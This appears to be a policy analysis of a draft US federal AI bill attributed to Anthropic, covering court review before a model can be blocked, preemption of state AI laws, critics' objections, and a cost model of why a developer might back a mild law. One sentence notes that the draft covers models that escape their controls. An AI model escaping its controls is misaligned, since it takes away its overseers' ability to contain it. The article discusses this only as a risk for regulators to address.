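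Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to go to federal court to block a dangerous model. It would need to make its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had found, and the judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluator. The judge would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft didn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

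Lansing cited Politico's report that the government could seek to block a model if there was an imminent risk of it killing "more than 50 people", and found the number shocking, though it is close to the casualty threshold in California's SB 53. The word "imminent" restricts the government more than the number does. If a model helped someone design a virus, a year might pass before anybody died, and a developer could argue that the danger was not yet imminent.

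Anthropic's draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It would go further than the FRONTIER Act by stopping state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make a court order against a dangerous model harder to get than it is now. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so stricter rules would require another act of Congress.

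Hashim thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some respects. It had good provisions on companies' security, and it covered models that escape their controls and AI systems that automate AI research. These are serious gaps after the summer's break-ins. But a developer could comply with good security rules and still release a model that was dangerous in its customers' hands.

Anthropic's argument for involving a court was reasonable, because a judge would have made Howard Lutnick produce evidence before he restricted the company's models in June. However, a court case might take too long if people were already using a dangerous model. The Center for American Progress's earlier proposal, a temporary restriction by the president followed by judicial review, handles that problem better. The one-sided list of harms is much harder to defend.

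After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He also suggested that future proposals would address some of the other objections. His answer suggests that some clauses of the draft may not be Anthropic's settled position, and companies often open negotiations by asking for more than they expect to get.

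### Does a mild proposal mean that a company fears a harsh law?

A developer might propose a mild law because it thinks Congress might otherwise pass a harsh one. Suppose the mild law would cost the developer $100 million and the harsh one $2 billion, and that passing the mild law would make the harsh one 70% less likely. If the developer sees a 10% chance of the harsh law, the mild law would save it an expected $140 million, more than its $100 million cost. At a 5% chance, the expected saving is only $70 million, and the developer should prefer to go without the mild law. The developer would break even at a chance of about 7%.

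Support for a mild federal law is weaker evidence that a developer fears a harsh one if the mild law also overrides state laws. If the mild law spared the developer $80 million in state compliance costs, its net cost would be $20 million, and the developer should support it if it saw at least a 1.4% chance of the harsh federal law. If state compliance cost more than $100 million, the developer should support the mild law even if it saw no chance of the harsh one. Anthropic's draft would override state laws, so the company's support for it could reflect a fear of the California and New York legislatures rather than Congress.

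The timing of Anthropic's draft partly fits the idea that the company feared Congress would act. Anthropic circulated it after the summer's break-ins, around the time senators were negotiating over a power to block models. But in Lyon and Maxwell's model, an industry that wants to placate a determined opponent has to concede more as the threat grows. Anthropic offered less than the FRONTIER Act already did, so campaigners had no reason to accept the draft as a substitute. Calvin said it made him "viscerally angry".

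Fear of the executive branch explains the draft's details better. The draft would require the Commerce Department, which had cut off Fable and Mythos, to go to court before blocking a model, and would not let it write new standards. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was more afraid that the government would enforce rules against Anthropic than worried about whether it could enforce them against everyone. A developer with that fear may want a statute even if it thinks Congress would otherwise do nothing.

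The draft would also suit a company that expected Congress to act once and then stop. It would override state laws and prevent the department from tightening the rules, so the company could rely on the Senate's 60-vote requirement to block anything stricter. The company would gain much less if it expected Congress to pass a new AI law every two years.
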